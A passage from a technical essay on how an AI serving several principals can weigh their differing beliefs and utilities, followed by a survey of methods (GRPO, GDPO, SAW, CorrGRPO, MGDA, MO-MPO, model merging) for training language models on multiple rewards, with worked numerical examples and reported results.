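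The robot can't carry out the cake bet if it gives Alice's utility a fixed weight r and Bob's 1 − r after seeing the colour. Giving Alice the cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and cutting it scores 20. Bob therefore gets the cake if r is below 1/3, Alice gets it if r is above 2/3, and they share it in between. The colour matters only if the robot uses it to break a tie at r = 1/3 or r = 2/3. Critch rules this out too, because however the tie is broken, Alice gets at most 20 at 1/3 and Bob gets at most 20 at 2/3.

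### How the weights shift

Fixed weights do work if the designer applies them to whole policies before the robot sees anything. Each source then judges a policy by its own beliefs. Drawing a policy at random at the start still averages each source's expectations, so the supporting-line argument applies, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some non-negative weights. Here Uⱼ is source j's utility, and Eⱼ is the expected value according to source j's beliefs.

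This determines what the agent should do later on. Suppose it has taken actions a and made observations o. The probability that source j gave to this history in advance is the product of two factors. One is the probability that the policy chooses those actions, which is the same for both sources because they know the policy. The other is Pⱼ(o | a), the probability that source j gives to the observations if the agent takes those actions. The first factor is common to both sources and can't affect the choice. The next action should therefore maximise

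w₁P₁(o | a) × E₁[U₁ | o, a, next action] + w₂P₂(o | a) × E₂[U₂ | o, a, next action],

on the assumption that the agent chooses its later actions by the same rule. A planner can solve this recursion backwards from the last step. After each observation, the agent multiplies each source's weight by the probability that the source had given to that observation. It also keeps using each source's own beliefs to predict how well an action will serve that source.

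In the cake example, when the camera shows red, each owner's starting weight of 0.5 is multiplied by the probability that owner gave to red. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, or 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and cutting it scores 20. If each owner had been only 60 per cent sure, the weights would have moved to 0.6 and 0.4. The robot would then have cut the cake, because the bet would have been worth only 18 to each owner.

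If the sources share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so every observation multiplies both weights by the same number. Their ratio never changes, and the rule reduces to the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

The weights change by the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, which Critch uses in his proof. He imagines a hidden coin that picks source 1 with probability w₁ and source 2 otherwise. The world then works as the chosen source believes, and only that source's utility counts. A policy is Pareto-optimal for the real sources exactly when it is the best policy in this imaginary problem for some choice of weights. (If a weight is zero, the policy may be only weakly Pareto-optimal.) The shifting weights are the agent's changing beliefs about the coin. But the coin is only a device for the proof. The weights start out as a measure of how much each person counts and then change as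 if they were probabilities, even though Alice's success in predicting the colour is no evidence that she deserves more cake.

### The frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built an agent that follows this rule and tested it in FrozenLake, a small grid world. Source 1 gave reward for reaching goal 1, and in its model of the world every move succeeds. Source 2 gave reward for reaching goal 2, and in its model each move fails with probability 0.2, sending the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. Desai et al. computed the policy in advance and then ran it in both kinds of world.

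In the world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2. Source 1 had assigned each successful move a probability of 1, and source 2 had assigned it 0.8. After eight successes, source 2's weight relative to source 1's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In the slippery world, the first move failed. Source 1 had assigned failure a probability of 0, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

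Desai and colleagues also simulated 100 runs from each point along these two paths to estimate the losing source's remaining expected reward. In the world without slips, source 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, and then fell sharply. This is consistent with source 2's belief that a slip would settle the bet in its favour. In the slippery world, source 1's expected reward was already low after the first move.

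The experiment shows that the rule behaves as the theorem predicts, but not much more. Reviewers for NeurIPS 2018, which published the paper, pointed out that the grid was tiny and fully visible to the agent. One added that the agent planned from known models and didn't learn from rewards, so the term "reinforcement learning" was misleading. Two doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough to use the method.

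The rule doesn't always discourage cheating, although one reviewer thought it would because a source gains weight by predicting well. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the camera shows red, the weights become 0.83 and 0.17, and she still gets the whole cake. If it shows green, they become 0.36 and 0.64, and the robot cuts the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. By her true beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. By his own beliefs, Bob expects 18 instead of 27. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems still to solve.

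The rule also needs sources that predict what the agent will observe. A grader that only scores finished answers makes no such predictions, so there is no basis for changing its weight.

### Spurious unanimity

Alice and Bob can't both be right about the colour. If Alice's probabilities are correct, Bob's expected score from the bet is 3 points, not the 27 he calculates. Whatever the colour, the owners get 30 points between them, 10 fewer than if they had cut the cake, because half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one.

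In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity "spurious" when people agree on a choice but disagree about the reasons for it. In his example, a poor country with old traditions could have a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to end the old way of life. The rest want it because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to that way of life. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to fund the bridge, because the two groups want it for opposite reasons.

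*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but if they agreed on the odds, at least one would refuse.

They propose that society should have to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. Under standard assumptions, this condition holds exactly when society's belief is a weighted combination of the individuals' beliefs and its utility is a weighted combination of their utilities. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's robot would give red a probability of one half and cut the cake.

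Mongin describes a theorem about an observer who maximises expected utility with one set of beliefs and one utility function, and who follows every unanimous preference, as the Pareto principle requires. When people differ in both beliefs and tastes, such an observer must generally copy one person's beliefs or one person's tastes, and under the stronger form of the Pareto principle no such observer exists. Critch's robot avoids this result because its preferences about who should have the cake depend on the colour, although neither owner's do.

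*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a less restrictive test. It accepts a change if everybody prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. Moving from the split to the cake bet fails this test. If q is the shared probability of red, Alice expects 30q and Bob expects 30(1 − q), and these can't both be above 20. Moving from the coin toss to the split passes, because it raises each person's expected return from 15 to 20 under any belief.

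The test allows many agreements between people who disagree. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but can't accept the risk. Barry thinks the chance is only 30 per cent, but he doesn't mind risk, so he provides the money in return for half the profit. They would still make this deal if they both held Agnes's belief or both held Barry's, because it depends on Barry being more willing to bear the risk and not on their disagreement.

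### In defence of the bet

One reply is that adults may bet if they want to. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks whether society should ever stop two investors who know they are trading only because their beliefs differ, if nobody else bears a cost. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* shows that a regulator would find it hard to decide consistently which trades to forbid. Suppose the regulator never objects to a trade between people with identical beliefs, never objects to several unrelated trades of this kind put together, and must accept each of two unrelated trades alone if it accepts them together. The only policy that meets all three conditions is to allow every trade.

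These arguments are about what a regulator may forbid. The designer of a shared robot has to choose some policy and isn't forbidding anything, so respect for the owners' freedom doesn't determine the choice unless they have asked for the bet.

Another reply is that averaging beliefs can also go wrong. Mongin gives the example of an urn of many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because the other ball is probably black. If both say odd, both must have drawn white, so the number is even, but any average of their beliefs still favours odd. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues can oblige society to follow a unanimous preference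 that everybody would give up after pooling their private information.

This problem is a reason for the sources to share information first instead of betting. Critch's theorem assumes that the sources already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He calls that assumption critical and suggests that in practice a source might give up some of its weight in exchange for another's information. Allowing people to have a range of probabilities instead of an exact one doesn't remove the conflict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the Pareto principle can be incompatible with respecting people's tastes even when everyone has the same range.

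The best defence of the bet is that it may be needed to get an agreement. Critch has in mind two countries that could share a powerful AI system or race to build rival ones. They will decide based on what they expect, whether or not they are right. In *New paper*, its announcement of Critch's result, MIRI adds that AI developers disagree widely about how hard it is to align an AI system with human values. A policy that each side finds more attractive than a simple compromise might persuade them to cooperate. If both sides would accept the simple compromise anyway, this defence doesn't apply, and a designer who cares about what they actually receive has good reason to choose the compromise.

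### After the camera shows red

The parties to an agreement that depends on a bet must also keep to it once they know the result. Once the camera shows red, Bob has good reason to ask for half the cake. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that openly including such bets could make contracts more attractive, provided that the parties still honour them after the bets are settled. Desai and colleagues measured the losing source's expectations because they worried that this source might end the cooperation.

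If Alice and Bob can both insist on half the cake after losing, the bet has the same result as splitting the cake. If only Bob can, Alice expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 from the bet, which is less than the 20 she would get by agreeing to split it, so she shouldn't sign. The problem is more serious for Critch's two countries, because the loser could go back to building its own system.

The losses can also build up from small disagreements. Suppose the agent observes a series of independent events that each happen with probability 0.6. Source 1 believes this, while source 2 believes the probability is 0.5. If both start with equal weights and 300 of the first 500 events happen, source 1's weight becomes more than 20,000 times source 2's. Source 2 has lost nearly all its influence because of a modest error about something that may not matter to either source.

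A designer could prevent this by setting a lower limit on each weight, but the sources would lose some of the gains they expected from betting. In the cake example, a limit just above one third would make the robot cut the cake whatever the colour, and Alice and Bob would each expect 20 instead of 27.

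## Training one model on several rewards at once

The earlier sections mostly assume that a designer can find the best policy for any objective. A language model learns through many small updates based on sampled answers, so the final policy also depends on how each update combines the rewards.

### GRPO on a summed reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for training one model on several rewards. Developers usually apply it to the sum of the rewards.

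1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, for example 4 or 16.
2. Each grader scores every answer, and the designer's weights turn the scores into one total R per answer.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, (R − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely and the tokens of answers with negative advantages less likely. A cap on how much a change in any token's probability can count, known as clipping, keeps the update small.

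Dividing by the standard deviation gives most prompts a signal of similar strength. The division cancels any factor applied to all the rewards, but multiplying only one reward by five still gives it five times as much weight relative to the others.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use two answers and two yes-or-no rewards to show that the division also discards information. The table leaves out a final rescaling step in their alternative method, also called GDPO.

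| Rewards of answer 1 | Rewards of answer 2 | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | (0, 2) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the second row, answer 2 earns both rewards and answer 1 earns neither, yet GRPO's signal is the same as in the first row. GRPO still favours the better answer for both prompts, but no more strongly for the second, where the reward gap is larger.

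The simplest fix is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model learned to choose tools about as well as with GDPO, but none of its answers had the right format. A likely reason is that GRPO's division amplifies the small format reward on prompts where the answers differ only in format.

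### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalises each reward separately before combining them. For each reward, it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, then takes a weighted sum of the results. Finally, it normalises these sums over the whole batch of prompts so that the updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

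Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, proposed the same separate normalisation for a model that identifies aircraft, flowers, cars and pets in pictures. They wanted to stop a quickly learned format reward from diluting the reward for accuracy.

*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, gives a general argument for the change. GRPO can't distinguish two answers with the same total reward, but normalising each reward separately usually can. Suppose one answer of four earns only reward 1, two earn only reward 2, and the last earns neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO gives the first an advantage of 0.73 and the next two 0.42 each, because reward 1 is rarer in this group.

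One example in *GDPO* doesn't work. Three answers earn (1, 1, 0) from reward 1 and (0, 0, 1) from reward 2, so each has a total of 1. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages. Each reward does so on its own, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages cancel exactly, so GDPO gives every answer zero advantage, as GRPO does.

In the tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and averaged the results of five runs. With the smaller model, 80.7 per cent of answers had the right format after GDPO, compared with 76.3 per cent after GRPO, and accuracy was 2.6 points higher. With the larger model, GDPO improved format by 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.7 points over GRPO.

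In a mathematics task, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for using at most 4,000 tokens. Before training on these rewards, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B answered 29.8 per cent of problems correctly on AIME, a difficult competition, but exceeded the token limit in 91.5 per cent of its answers. GDPO reduced that share to 6.5 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4 per cent. GRPO reduced it to 10.8 per cent, but accuracy fell to 23.1 per cent. With two larger models, both methods lowered accuracy on AIME, though GDPO lowered it less.

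A coding task added a third reward, for programs that run without errors. On all four benchmarks, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer buggy programs and fewer overlong answers.

*Two is better than one* (2026) also supports separate normalisation. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two combined signals, one of them the model's own certainty, and changed only the normalisation. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and drifted down with summing.

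### How separate normalisation changes the weights

*Two is better than one* argues that summing first reweights the rewards without saying so, because the one with the larger spread dominates. But separate normalisation also changes the weights, relative to the sum the designer wrote down. GDPO's advantage, before the final rescaling, is

Σₖ (wₖ / σₖ) × (rₖ − the group's mean of rₖ),

where σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k within the group. The real weight on reward k is therefore wₖ/σₖ, which differs between prompts and changes as the model learns.

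GDPO in effect applies the variance rule from the section on rescaling to each prompt separately, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the model samples plans A, B and C for one prompt. Plan C then has the highest advantage under both GRPO and GDPO. If the model also samples plan D, worth (0, −90), GRPO still ranks C first, but GDPO gives A an advantage of 1.64 and C only 1.39, because D's very low reward for resident 2 shrinks the differences between that resident's normalized rewards for the other plans.

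For a yes-or-no reward that a share p of answers earns, σ is √(p(1 − p)). The factor 1/σ is 2 when half the answers earn the reward and about 4.1 when 15 out of 16 do, so a reward the model earns on nearly every answer can count about twice as much as one it earns half the time.

For large groups, and ignoring clipping, we can work out what GDPO is trying to maximise on each prompt. It isn't the sum of wₖpₖ but

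Σₖ 2wₖ arcsin √pₖ,

because the slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). With equal weights, a policy that earns two rewards with probabilities 1 and 0.1 scores 3.79. A policy that earns each with probability 0.6 scores only 3.54, although its plain sum is higher, at 1.2 against 1.1. This objective can favour perfecting one reward over doing fairly well on both.

### When changing a weight has little effect

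Liu and colleagues found that lowering a reward's weight may hardly change behaviour. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with a weight of 1 on correctness and a weight of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 on length. At 0.75 and 0.5, the model kept to the token limit almost as strictly as at 1. It clearly wrote more overlong answers to AIME problems only at 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness, so the model satisfies it first at most of the weights.

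With GRPO, lowering the weight on length can also have no effect, because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the total rewards. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the totals differ only because of length. Halving the weight on length then halves both the differences and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The model still gets a full-strength signal to write less on the problems where it most needs to think longer.

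A gated reward avoids this by rewarding a short answer only if it is also correct. When all the answers are wrong, none earns the length reward, so training doesn't favour the short ones. Under GDPO, gating raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent and overlong answers from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent. With gating, lowering the length weight steadily increased overlong answers, as expected.

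*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, also recommends gating secondary rewards behind correctness. It reports four failed runs with a method it calls Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, which normalised each reward separately. None beat a single gated reward, which the book attributes to dilution of the correctness signal. The runs are weak evidence against separate normalisation, because one crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory.

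### Rewards the model has already learned

Two further methods reduce the weight of rewards from which the model has little left to learn. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that GDPO can turn noise into a strong signal. In their example with four answers, differences of 0.05 in a nearly mastered reward become 1.41 after normalisation, close to the 1.73 from a real success on another reward. This is enough to reverse the ranking of two answers.

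Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) divides each reward's standard deviation over the batch by its mean, then weights each reward by its share of the total of these ratios. For a yes-or-no reward earned with probability p, the ratio is √((1 − p)/p). With two such rewards, one earned 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change its ratio, but adding one does, so SAW first shifts rewards that can be zero or negative by their lowest possible value.

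A rarely earned reward may not be worth learning, but SAW can still give it a very large weight. For example, a faulty grader that approves 1 per cent of answers at random has a ratio of about 10.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SA-MRPO, which multiplies each reward's weight in GDPO by (1 − s)^γ. Here s is the reward's batch average as a fraction of its range, and γ controls the strength of the correction. Setting γ to 0 gives GDPO.

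Suppose the format reward is at 95 per cent of its maximum and correctness is at 40 per cent. With γ = 0.75, SA-MRPO gives correctness about 6.4 times the weight of format. If an answer has normalised scores of 1 on format and −0.5 on correctness, GDPO adds them to get 0.5 and reinforces the answer, while SA-MRPO weights them first, gets about −0.24 and discourages it. SA-MRPO's total becomes negative when γ passes 0.28.

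In mathematics tests with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but it exceeded the token limit more often in 10 of them. Each result comes from a single training run. SA-MRPO has no constraint to keep a mastered reward from getting worse. As with SAW, a low average may reflect a noisy grader instead of room to improve. Further tests by Wang and colleagues showed that SA-MRPO is sensitive to corrupted length rewards.

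### Keeping the sum and changing the denominator

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's summed reward and changes only the number it is divided by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances between all pairs of its parts, including each part with itself. Rewards with large values therefore dominate GRPO's denominator. In one of the paper's examples, one of three rewards accounts for 91 per cent of the variance.

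CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. With two rewards whose correlation is ρ, the denominator is √(2 + 2ρ), so updates become smaller when the rewards agree and larger when they conflict.

The table shows the advantages when plans A, B and C are treated as three answers to one prompt, first with the original rewards and then with resident 2's reward multiplied by five. It again omits GDPO's final rescaling.

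| Method | A, B and C on the original scale | A, B and C after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.58, −0.58, 1.15 | −1.15, 0.62, 0.53 |
| GDPO | −0.38, −0.38, 0.76 | −0.38, −0.38, 0.76 |
| CorrGRPO | −3.1, −3.1, 6.1 | −39.7, 21.4, 18.3 |

Within a prompt, CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same positive number. It therefore ranks the plans exactly as GRPO does and is just as sensitive to the rescaling. Any improvement over GRPO must come from how much each prompt counts and how large the updates are. If all the rewards become five times as large, CorrGRPO's advantages do too, while GRPO's stay the same.

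Hu and colleagues note that duplicating a reward doesn't double the advantage. This is also true of GRPO when the two copies are the only rewards. If there is a third reward, the duplicated one still counts twice in the sum under either method.

The formula can also produce extreme values. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity 0.5, and the group contains one correct long answer and one wrong short one. The correlation between the two rewards is −1, so the denominator falls to the small constant that prevents division by zero. With the constant in the published code, the advantages are 250 and −250, whereas GRPO's would be 0.71 and −0.71. A correlation of −1 is less common in larger groups.

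The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of four sizes on 2,641 programming problems, with seven rewards for qualities such as format, successful execution, passing all tests and speed. CorrGRPO had the highest average score over four coding benchmarks at every size. Adding CorrGRPO's denominator to GDPO slightly lowered GDPO's average, from 48.9 to 48.2. This change only multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, so there was little reason to expect a gain.

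Another test rewarded agents equally for completing a user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 42.0 on a benchmark that combines both goals. Training with GRPO lowered the score to 31.4, while training with CorrGRPO instead raised it to 47.9.

### Where the results disagree

The following comparisons include both GRPO and GDPO. All scores are average accuracy in per cent.

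| Task and model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, benchmark version 3, 1.5B | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 | |
| Tool calling, benchmark version 3, 3B | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 | |
| Tool calling, benchmark version 4, 1.5B | 31.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 34.0 (GDPO with SAW) |
| Tool calling, benchmark version 4, 3B | 34.6 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 36.6 (GDPO with SAW) |
| Code, 1.5B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 (CorrGRPO) |
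| Code, 7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 (CorrGRPO) |
| Mathematics with a length reward, 7B | 47.8 | 33.2 | 42.6 | 49.9 (SA-MRPO) |

Liu and colleagues report that GDPO beats GRPO on tool calling at both model sizes. A study by He and colleagues trained the same model families on the same two rewards and found that GRPO beat GDPO at 3 billion parameters. That study used a later version of the benchmark and averaged over four evaluation runs. Averaging over evaluation runs doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated, so the study's gaps of about a point could be chance.

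In the coding tests by Hu and colleagues, GDPO scored within 0.2 points of GRPO at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. The gap was large only on the mathematics test, where it was more than 9 points.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* also compares the newer methods directly in that test, with two or three training runs each. SAW averaged 47.4 per cent and SA-MRPO 49.9 per cent, with answers of almost equal length. The standard deviations between runs were 1.7 and 2.1 points, so their ranking is uncertain. Two other adaptive methods, DVAO and GD²PO, scored 40.0 and 39.5 per cent, below plain GDPO.

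Most of the trained models in this test were less accurate than the untrained one, which scored 47.8 per cent but used 2,212 tokens per answer. SA-MRPO used 856 and GDPO used 487. Part of the difference in accuracy thus reflects how much each method shortened the answers. A designer who wanted the shortest answers might still choose GDPO.

### Updates that improve every reward

None of these methods guarantees that an update will raise every reward. An alternative is to compute a separate gradient for each reward and look for a direction that raises them all. A gradient lists how fast a return rises as each of the model's parameters increases. A small step d changes return k by roughly the dot product gₖ · d, where gₖ is the gradient for reward k.

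Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients of its two rewards are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Their sum is (−1, 1), whose dot product is −1 with g₁ and 3 with g₂, so a small step along the sum lowers reward 1 and raises reward 2.

The minimum-norm rule chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. *DeepMTL2R* (2026), a software library for ranking search results by several criteria, includes the best-known version, MGDA, among its 21 algorithms. For two gradients, the weight on g₁ is

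w = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / |g₂ − g₁|²,

or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range. Here g₂ − g₁ = (−3, 1), so w = 7/10. The direction is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), and its dot product with each gradient is 0.1. Both rewards improve.

This works because d is the point closest to zero on the line segment between the two gradients. If g₁ · d were smaller than |d|², moving a little from d towards g₁ would bring the point closer to zero, which is impossible. The same holds for g₂, so both rewards improve at a rate of at least |d|². If d is zero, no direction improves both rewards at once, at least for small steps, and training stops.

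Rescaling a reward changes the direction. If reward 2 is five times as large, g₂ becomes (−10, 5), the weights become about 0.92 and 0.08, and the direction becomes (0.17, 0.38). In the original units, reward 1 now gains 0.17 and reward 2 only 0.03. Scaling up a reward therefore reduces its influence, whereas in a weighted sum it increases it. The rule resembles max-min because it equalises the two gains in the units it is given. Dividing each gradient by its length first removes the dependence on scale, so the direction in the example is about (0.05, 0.22) whether or not reward 2 is scaled up.

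The basic rule also stops training when any one reward reaches its maximum, even if others could still improve, because that reward's gradient is zero and so the shortest combination of gradients is zero too. The rule doesn't let the designer choose among Pareto-optimal policies, since it may stop at any of them. In reinforcement learning, the gradients are noisy estimates, so a direction that appears to improve every reward may not.

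*SIMS* (2026) notes that methods of this kind usually have to compute and store a gradient for each task, which takes a lot of time and memory. He et al. consider this prohibitive for large language models. In their experiments, a baseline that set the weights from gradients improved on plain GRPO or GDPO in three of four tool-calling comparisons and did worse in the fourth. SAW, which doesn't need separate gradients, was slightly ahead of this baseline in all four.

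### Limiting each objective's influence

MO-MPO, introduced in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020), makes the trade-off independent of reward scale by limiting how far each objective may pull the policy. The agent learns a separate function Qₖ(s, a) for each objective, which estimates the return from taking action a in situation s. It then computes an improved policy for each objective,

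qₖ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(Qₖ(s, a) / ηₖ),

where π is the current policy. The agent sets the temperature ηₖ so that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between qₖ and π equals a limit εₖ chosen by the designer. Finally, it fits a single new policy to all the improved ones.

A larger εₖ gives objective k more influence. Multiplying a reward by five multiplies both Qₖ and the temperature ηₖ that meets the limit εₖ by five, so Qₖ/ηₖ and qₖ stay the same.

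Suppose the agent currently picks plans A, B and C with equal probability and both temperatures are 10. The improved policy for resident 1 picks them with probabilities of about 0.46, 0.17 and 0.37, and the one for resident 2 uses 0.17, 0.46 and 0.37. Their average is 0.31, 0.31 and 0.37, so the agent becomes more likely to pick plan C, the compromise. This depends on taking small steps. If the limits were so loose that each improved policy became the resident's individual optimum, the average would be the coin toss between A and B.

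*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a follow-up called DiME (Distillation of a Mixture of Experts). DiME expresses the trade-off as weights αₖ on the improved policies and chooses the new policy that minimises Σₖ αₖ × KL(qₖ, π_new). A designer may find a weight of 0.7 easier to interpret than a limit on divergence. A weighted sum of rewards instead puts Σₖ αₖQₖ inside a single exponential, so the result depends on the size of each Qₖ as well as its weight.

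MO-MPO needs an improvement step that meets each limit exactly, which the formula above can do but policy-gradient methods can't. DiME doesn't need this, but it is independent of reward scale only if its improvement step is too, for example when the temperatures adjust to meet a limit. With fixed temperatures, larger rewards again have more influence.

Scale independence has the same drawback here as in GDPO. If an objective barely distinguishes between actions, its temperature falls until tiny differences use up the whole limit. Finding the right trade-off also takes work. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* produced a range of policies by training with many different limits, which it acknowledges takes a lot of computation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues instead train one policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change them without retraining.

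### Are the special methods better than a tuned sum?

In 2022, Kurin et al. and Xin et al. found that a simple weighted sum, properly tuned, matched more elaborate methods for combining objectives in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks.

Later work has largely accepted that finding. *AutoScale* (2025) says that many large-scale studies find weighted sums comparable to or better than the alternatives, and that the main open problem is finding good weights without much computation. It proposes a way to find them in a single training run. *SIMS* also combines the tasks into one objective, to avoid computing separate gradients, but notes that a linear sum can miss trade-offs where the boundary of the achievable set curves inward.

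Tuned weighted sums may do so well because, in a finite problem with randomised policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the rewards. Where this holds, a specialised method can make the weights easier to find or training more reliable, but it can't achieve a better trade-off than a sum with the right weights.

The 2026 experiments on language models don't settle the question, because they mostly compare new methods with fixed weights that appear less carefully tuned. Liu and colleagues come closest to a fair test. They tried four length weights with both GRPO and GDPO, with and without gating, and report that GDPO balanced accuracy and length better throughout, but they varied only the length weight, and only on one model.

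The newer methods often have their own settings to tune. SA-MRPO, for instance, used γ = 0.25 in one experiment and 0.75 in another, and 0.5 did best in a third. A fair comparison would give the weighted sum as many trial runs as the method meant to replace it. The results may be close, since CorrGRPO beat GDPO on code while keeping the designer's fixed weights.

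## Merging models trained on separate rewards

Developers can train a separate model on each reward and merge the finished models, instead of retraining a model on a weighted sum whenever the reward weights change. They merge the models by averaging their parameters, multiplying their output probabilities, or training a new model to imitate them all.

Merged models can find compromises like plan C, even though merging sounds like the mixture. They can do this because of a penalty that developers add to the reward for another reason.

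### The penalty and the geometric mean

A language model trained too hard on an imperfect reward gets worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Developers therefore usually maximise

E[R(y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where y is a complete answer, π_ref is a reference model (normally the model before this training), and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. The best policy is

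π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of π*. It becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π*), which is largest when π equals π*.

Now suppose the designer trains one model on each reward, with the same reference and the same β. Raising each model's probability for y to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ = π_ref(y)^(w₁ + w₂) × exp((w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y))/β) / constant.

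If the weights add up to 1, the right side is the formula for the best policy under the weighted sum of the rewards. The normalised product, a weighted geometric mean, is therefore the policy that ideal joint training would find. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to several other penalties.

In the television example, let the reference choose A, B and C equally often, with β = 2 and equal weights.

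| Policy | A | B | C | Return to source 1 | Return to source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on reward 1 | 73% | 0.5% | 27% | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Trained on reward 2 | 0.5% | 73% | 27% | 2.2 | 9.4 |
| Arithmetic mean | 37% | 37% | 27% | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Geometric mean | 15% | 15% | 69% | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Plan C is fairly likely under both models, while Plan A is very likely under one and almost impossible under the other. Before normalising, the geometric mean of the two probabilities is about 0.06 for A and 0.27 for C. Choosing between the models by coin toss gives each plan the arithmetic mean of its two probabilities, and this mixture gets less reward than the untrained reference.

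A weaker penalty widens the gap. With β = 0.5, the geometric mean picks C more than 99 per cent of the time and returns about 8.0, while the arithmetic mean returns about 5.1.

The geometric mean maximises reward minus the penalty, so it doesn't always have the higher return. If C were worth only 3 to each resident and β were 2, the geometric mean would return 4.7 and the arithmetic mean 4.9.

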